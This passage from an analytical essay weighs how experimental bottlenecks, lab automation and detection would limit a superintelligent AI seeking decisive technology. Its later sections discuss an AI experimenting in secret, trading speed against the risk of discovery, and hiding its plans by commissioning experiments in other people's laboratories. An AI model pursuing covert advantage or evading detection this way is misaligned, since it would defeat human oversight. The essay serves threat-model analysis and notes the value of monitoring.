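Governments could see the growth and still fail to stop it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win. A robot economy would also bring its neighbours cheap goods, so many people would have reasons to leave it alone. A government worried about a rival's factories would still have to decide that stopping them was worth a war.

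### Does this refute the argument?

The sceptical argument, as stated, is only about invention. A robot economy that doubles every year is not a counterexample, because it involves few inventions and almost nothing about it is hidden. In that sense, the reply changes the subject from invention to organisation.

But shifting the subject from new designs to production is fair if somebody uses the argument as a reason to feel safe. Premise 3 can naturally be read as covering gains from both. On that reading, it would probably be false if one producer could double its output every year for a decade while others could not. Binder's yearly estimate does not require an AI to predict how an unfamiliar material will behave.

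For this to happen, robots would need to do nearly all skilled physical work, which they are far from doing in 2026, and rivals would have to fail to copy or stop the leader for several years. Rapid progress in AI makes the first condition fairly likely to be met eventually. The second is much more doubtful if doubling takes a year, since rivals would see the growth and have AIs too. It would be easier to meet if doubling took a month, but the designs for growth that fast include parts that still need testing.

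## If the design needs experiments: time, errors and detection

Suppose the first half of premise 4 is right, and decisive technology is possible only where models are too inaccurate to build from. An AI that wanted such technology would have to make things, test them and learn from the failures, as human inventors do. How much this protects everyone else depends on how long the tests take and whether people would notice and object.

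### What an AI loses by having to test

titotal took up this question in 2023, in answer to people who thought an AI that could not calculate a design would simply run the necessary experiments. titotal thought the difference would matter a great deal, starting with the time. If every step of a plan works as calculated, the whole plan might take days or weeks. If a step fails, somebody has to find out why, which can mean buying a building, hiring staff and shipping samples between laboratories.

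An AI that can't calculate everything exactly will also make mistakes. Most failed tests do little harm, and a designer learns from them, but some mistakes can't be undone. titotal's examples include a janitor reporting a suspicious laboratory and a weapon going off early and warning everyone.

Every experiment also gives people a chance to discover the plan, especially if they are looking. Discovery would hurt the AI badly, because people can survive without computers or electricity and it cannot. titotal expects that people who found out would be willing to shut off the power and bomb data centres, and suggests that watching for experiments by AIs could be valuable safety work. Other AIs could help with this monitoring.

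An AI that replaced a test with a very long calculation could still attract attention. titotal points out that a model spending half its computing power on simulating proteins would run slowly, and its engineers might investigate why.

### Faster thought, same laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip, of which two hours are travel on horseback. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. By the formula in the last section, with a share f = 2/3 of the trip going s = 10 times faster, the whole trip gets faster by

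1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) = 1 / (1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5.

Even instant travel would make the trip only three times faster.

A laboratory programme works the same way. One might have 100 rounds of experiments, each dependent on the results of the last. If each round took a week of planning and interpretation, a week of handling samples, and a week of waiting for something to grow or react, human researchers would need 300 weeks, or 5.8 years. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would save nearly all the time spent on planning and interpretation, but the programme would still take 3.8 years.

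The result depends heavily on f, which varies by field. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could speed up 90% of the work in pure mathematics but only 30% in commercial aviation, which limits the overall speed-up to 10 times and 1.4 times. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Chinese account of the study, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), today's AI could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new project. The median is 38%, which by the formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.6 times. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that output in statistics and computer science could rise 15- or 16-fold if AI did every step that isn't physical, but that these figures are scenarios and not forecasts. Those two fields are the best case because they need little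 laboratory work.

Many scientists say that testing is already falling behind. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments. Hall notes that the survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

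Codreanu told Gamble, for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), that the survey did not measure the quality of the untested ideas. A long list of poor ideas would be a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a better thinker could discard most of them. But Gamble points out that in physical fields, checking a model's prediction means doing the experiment. The survey is therefore decent evidence that making ideas easier to generate does not automatically speed up discovery, at least with AI that assists human scientists.

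### Getting more out of old data

The formula treats the physical part of the work as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that a good enough thinker would shrink that part too, starting with tests whose results could be worked out from existing data.

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as an example. They say that it took eight years for anyone to test the theory on new data, at the solar eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers had no need to wait because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The history also supports them in a way they don't mention. When Einstein first calculated how much the Sun would bend starlight, in 1911, he got half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had managed to measure the effect.

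But Einstein could check his theory against Mercury only because astronomers had been recording the planet's position for more than a century. No such records exist for a catalyst that nobody has made. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks the relevant data do not exist until someone acts in the world, and that learning more efficiently from data doesn't help when there are none. Reed is thinking largely of tasks such as running a large company, where the answer depends on what other people want. Materials are easier because they obey known equations, so a designer can replace some measurements with slow, accurate calculations.

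There is probably also a lot left to find in published work. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) is sceptical that AI will transform the world quickly, but expects it to unearth many insights from papers that no human has time to read. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson did this by hand. He noticed that some papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil made blood thinner. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, but doctors still had to run a trial to know whether it worked. Three years later, a small trial found that it helped some patients.

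### Choosing better experiments

When the data run out, a better thinker might still need fewer tests. The clearest measurement of this comes from AI research, where experiments run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill should not have affected the comparison much. Each attempt had 40 hours on one advanced AI chip.

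Claude Opus 5.5 used this experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the experimental time to reach the same score. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it kept doubling for another year and the gain carried over to laboratories, the programme would take about three rounds instead of 100.

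That condition may well not hold. The problems came with fast, accurate scores, whereas a chemist may wait weeks for an ambiguous result. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from an earlier model on four of the problems, the model's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. None of the 540 submissions Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component, though neither did the experts' submissions.

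They also tested whether models could predict the results of experiments, since a researcher can skip a test whose outcome is already clear. The simplest guess is that the next score will equal the last one. The models have closed half the gap between that guess's error and the unavoidable error from random variation. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by about 2030. But *rTaste* (2026), which asked AI agents to propose cheap experiments and forecast the results, found them worse at judging their own proposals.

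So thinking replaces some testing, and AI is quickly getting better at it. The sceptic can still object that nobody has shown a comparable gain with physical materials, where contamination and missing measurements limit how well anyone can predict results.

### Many tests at once

Running tests in parallel saves the most time when they don't depend on one another's results. About a quarter of Claude's protein designs bound to their targets, so finding one that worked would take about four tests on average if they were run one at a time. Testing 30 designs at once would usually find one in a single round.

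But the tests often have to happen in order. Suppose a process has six stages with ten options each, only one option works at each stage, and nobody can judge a stage until all the earlier ones work. A researcher can settle one stage per round with ten tests, or several stages at once by testing every combination of their options.

| Rounds | Stages settled per round | Tests per round | Total tests |
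|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the number of rounds from six to three takes five times as many tests, which an AI with money could afford. Doing everything in one round takes a million tests, which is probably impractical for most physical experiments.

A clever designer can sometimes avoid this delay by combining tests and working out afterwards what each result means, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Suppose one of 1,000 ingredients spoils a mixture. A chemist numbers the ingredients in binary and makes ten mixtures, each containing all the ingredients whose number has a 1 in a particular position. The spoiled mixtures show which positions have a 1 in the bad ingredient's number, so one round of ten tests identifies it. This works only if the other ingredients don't affect each other, and in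 an unfamiliar chemical system they might.

### Faster equipment

An AI could also build instruments that run the same test faster. The Human Genome Project, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, is stronger evidence for this if we include what happened afterwards. The project took thirteen years, but in 2022 a Stanford-led team sequenced a patient's genome in just over five hours. Having the project's sequence to work from made that team's job much easier, but better machines also made sequencing vastly faster. Engineers needed about two decades to develop those machines. The original project also left out roughly 8% of the genome, which researchers completed only in 2022, with the help of machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

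titotal has a good objection to one version of this reply. An AI with a working nanofactory could probably do experiments very fast, but that doesn't help if it needs the experiments to build the nanofactory. Early tests have to use the equipment that people already have.

That equipment is improving. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University changed an automated laboratory that makes quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, so that it varies the mixture continuously and measures it as it flows past. This produces at least ten times as much data in the same time as earlier systems, which waited for the reaction to finish before measuring the product. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* reported that an AI model connected to robots at Ginkgo Bioworks had cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40%. The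 model proposed experiments, received the results and proposed more.

Automated laboratories now work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). As the title suggests, they still need human help. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that robots can do only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

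The table applies these gains to the 100-round programme. It uses the factor of 2.3 from TasteVal and assumes that robots working day and night finish the handling in a quarter of the time. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human researchers) | 100 | 3 | 5.8 years |
| Thinking takes almost no time | 100 | 2 | 3.8 years |
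| Better choice of experiments | 43 | 2 | 1.7 years |
| Robots handle the samples | 43 | 1.25 | 1 year |
| A new test halves the waiting | 43 | 0.75 | 7 months |

Together, the changes make the programme about nine times faster, though none alone makes it more than 2.3 times faster. Considering only the speed of thought would therefore badly overestimate the delay.

Some waiting is much harder to shorten. If a part has to last for a year, the surest test is to run it for a year. Engineers often speed up such tests by heating the part so that it wears out sooner, but they have to know that heat causes the same kind of damage as time. They usually know this for well-studied materials, but with a new one they may have to run the slow test at least once to find out whether they can trust the fast one.

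### Devices that work whichever theory is right

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest skipping tests by building a device that works under every plausible theory. Their example, satellite clocks, is slightly different because the engineers did run a test. When NTS-2, a forerunner of the GPS satellites, launched in 1977, some still doubted that its clock would need a correction for relativity. The engineers built in the correction but left it switched off. They measured the clock for about 20 days, found that its rate matched Einstein's prediction to within 1%, and then turned the correction on.

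They still had to do the test, but the design let them do it in orbit and use the same satellite afterwards. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and an AI could do something similar with more theories. The approach works only if the device survives an error long enough for the AI to detect and correct it. A clock that gains 38 millionths of a second a day can run for three weeks before it is corrected, but a rocket engine that becomes unstable can't run that long.

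Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers experiment constantly with software, because mistakes do little harm, but think much harder before launching a space probe and equip it to run many kinds of experiments remotely. Many probes work on their first flight, but their builders mostly use well-tested parts, and they shake, heat and freeze the finished probe on the ground to find its faults. They still miss some faults. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars orbiter because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

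Speed can also make mistakes worse. The robotic laboratory at Berkeley apparently repeated the same kind of mistake many times before outside chemists pointed it out. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the best human experts were better than AI models at judging whether an improvement was real. The experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas one leading model rarely repeated an experiment. Repeating experiments seems an easy habit to teach, so the model's failure to do it is weak evidence about a superintelligence. The permanent mistakes that titotal describes are harder to avoid, because they often depend on facts about people that no laboratory test would reveal.

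### If people are willing to run the tests

An AI that experimented in secret would often have to choose between working quickly and staying hidden, because finishing sooner can take more tests and each test could raise an alarm. If each test has an independent 1% chance of doing so, 60 tests raise at least one alarm 45% of the time, and 300 tests do so 95% of the time. In the six-stage example, finishing in half as many rounds would therefore make discovery much more likely. The 1% figure is only illustrative, and tests that share staff and suppliers would not be independent, but a bigger laboratory is generally easier to notice.

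An AI might not need to hide its experiments, however. Companies and governments regularly pay for experiments, and many would gladly run those that a superintelligence recommended. Nobody would have to detect this work, because the customers would have asked for it. Riddle (2026) reports in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* that Ginkgo's laboratory already takes pharmaceutical, agricultural and government contracts. Its projects include microbes for better fertiliser and proteins that help to make snow.

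In that case people would see the experiments but not want to stop them. To raise an alarm, someone would have to realise what the finished technology could do and who would control it, which is much harder than noticing that a laboratory exists. The sceptic's conclusion would still be literally true, since the invention would not be hidden, but it would offer little comfort, because the plan would no longer need the secrecy that made it fragile.

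Open research has its own safeguard because other people learn from it. Staff change jobs, customers want explanations, and rivals can repeat an experiment once they know it worked. If an AI developed its inventions in other people's laboratories, it would struggle to keep them to itself, so its lead would probably be shorter than if it had worked alone.

The atomic bomb shows how much difference detection can make when a government wants the result. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin. Neither his warning nor later Soviet spying stopped or even slowed the American project, but the spying helped the Soviet Union catch up by 1949.
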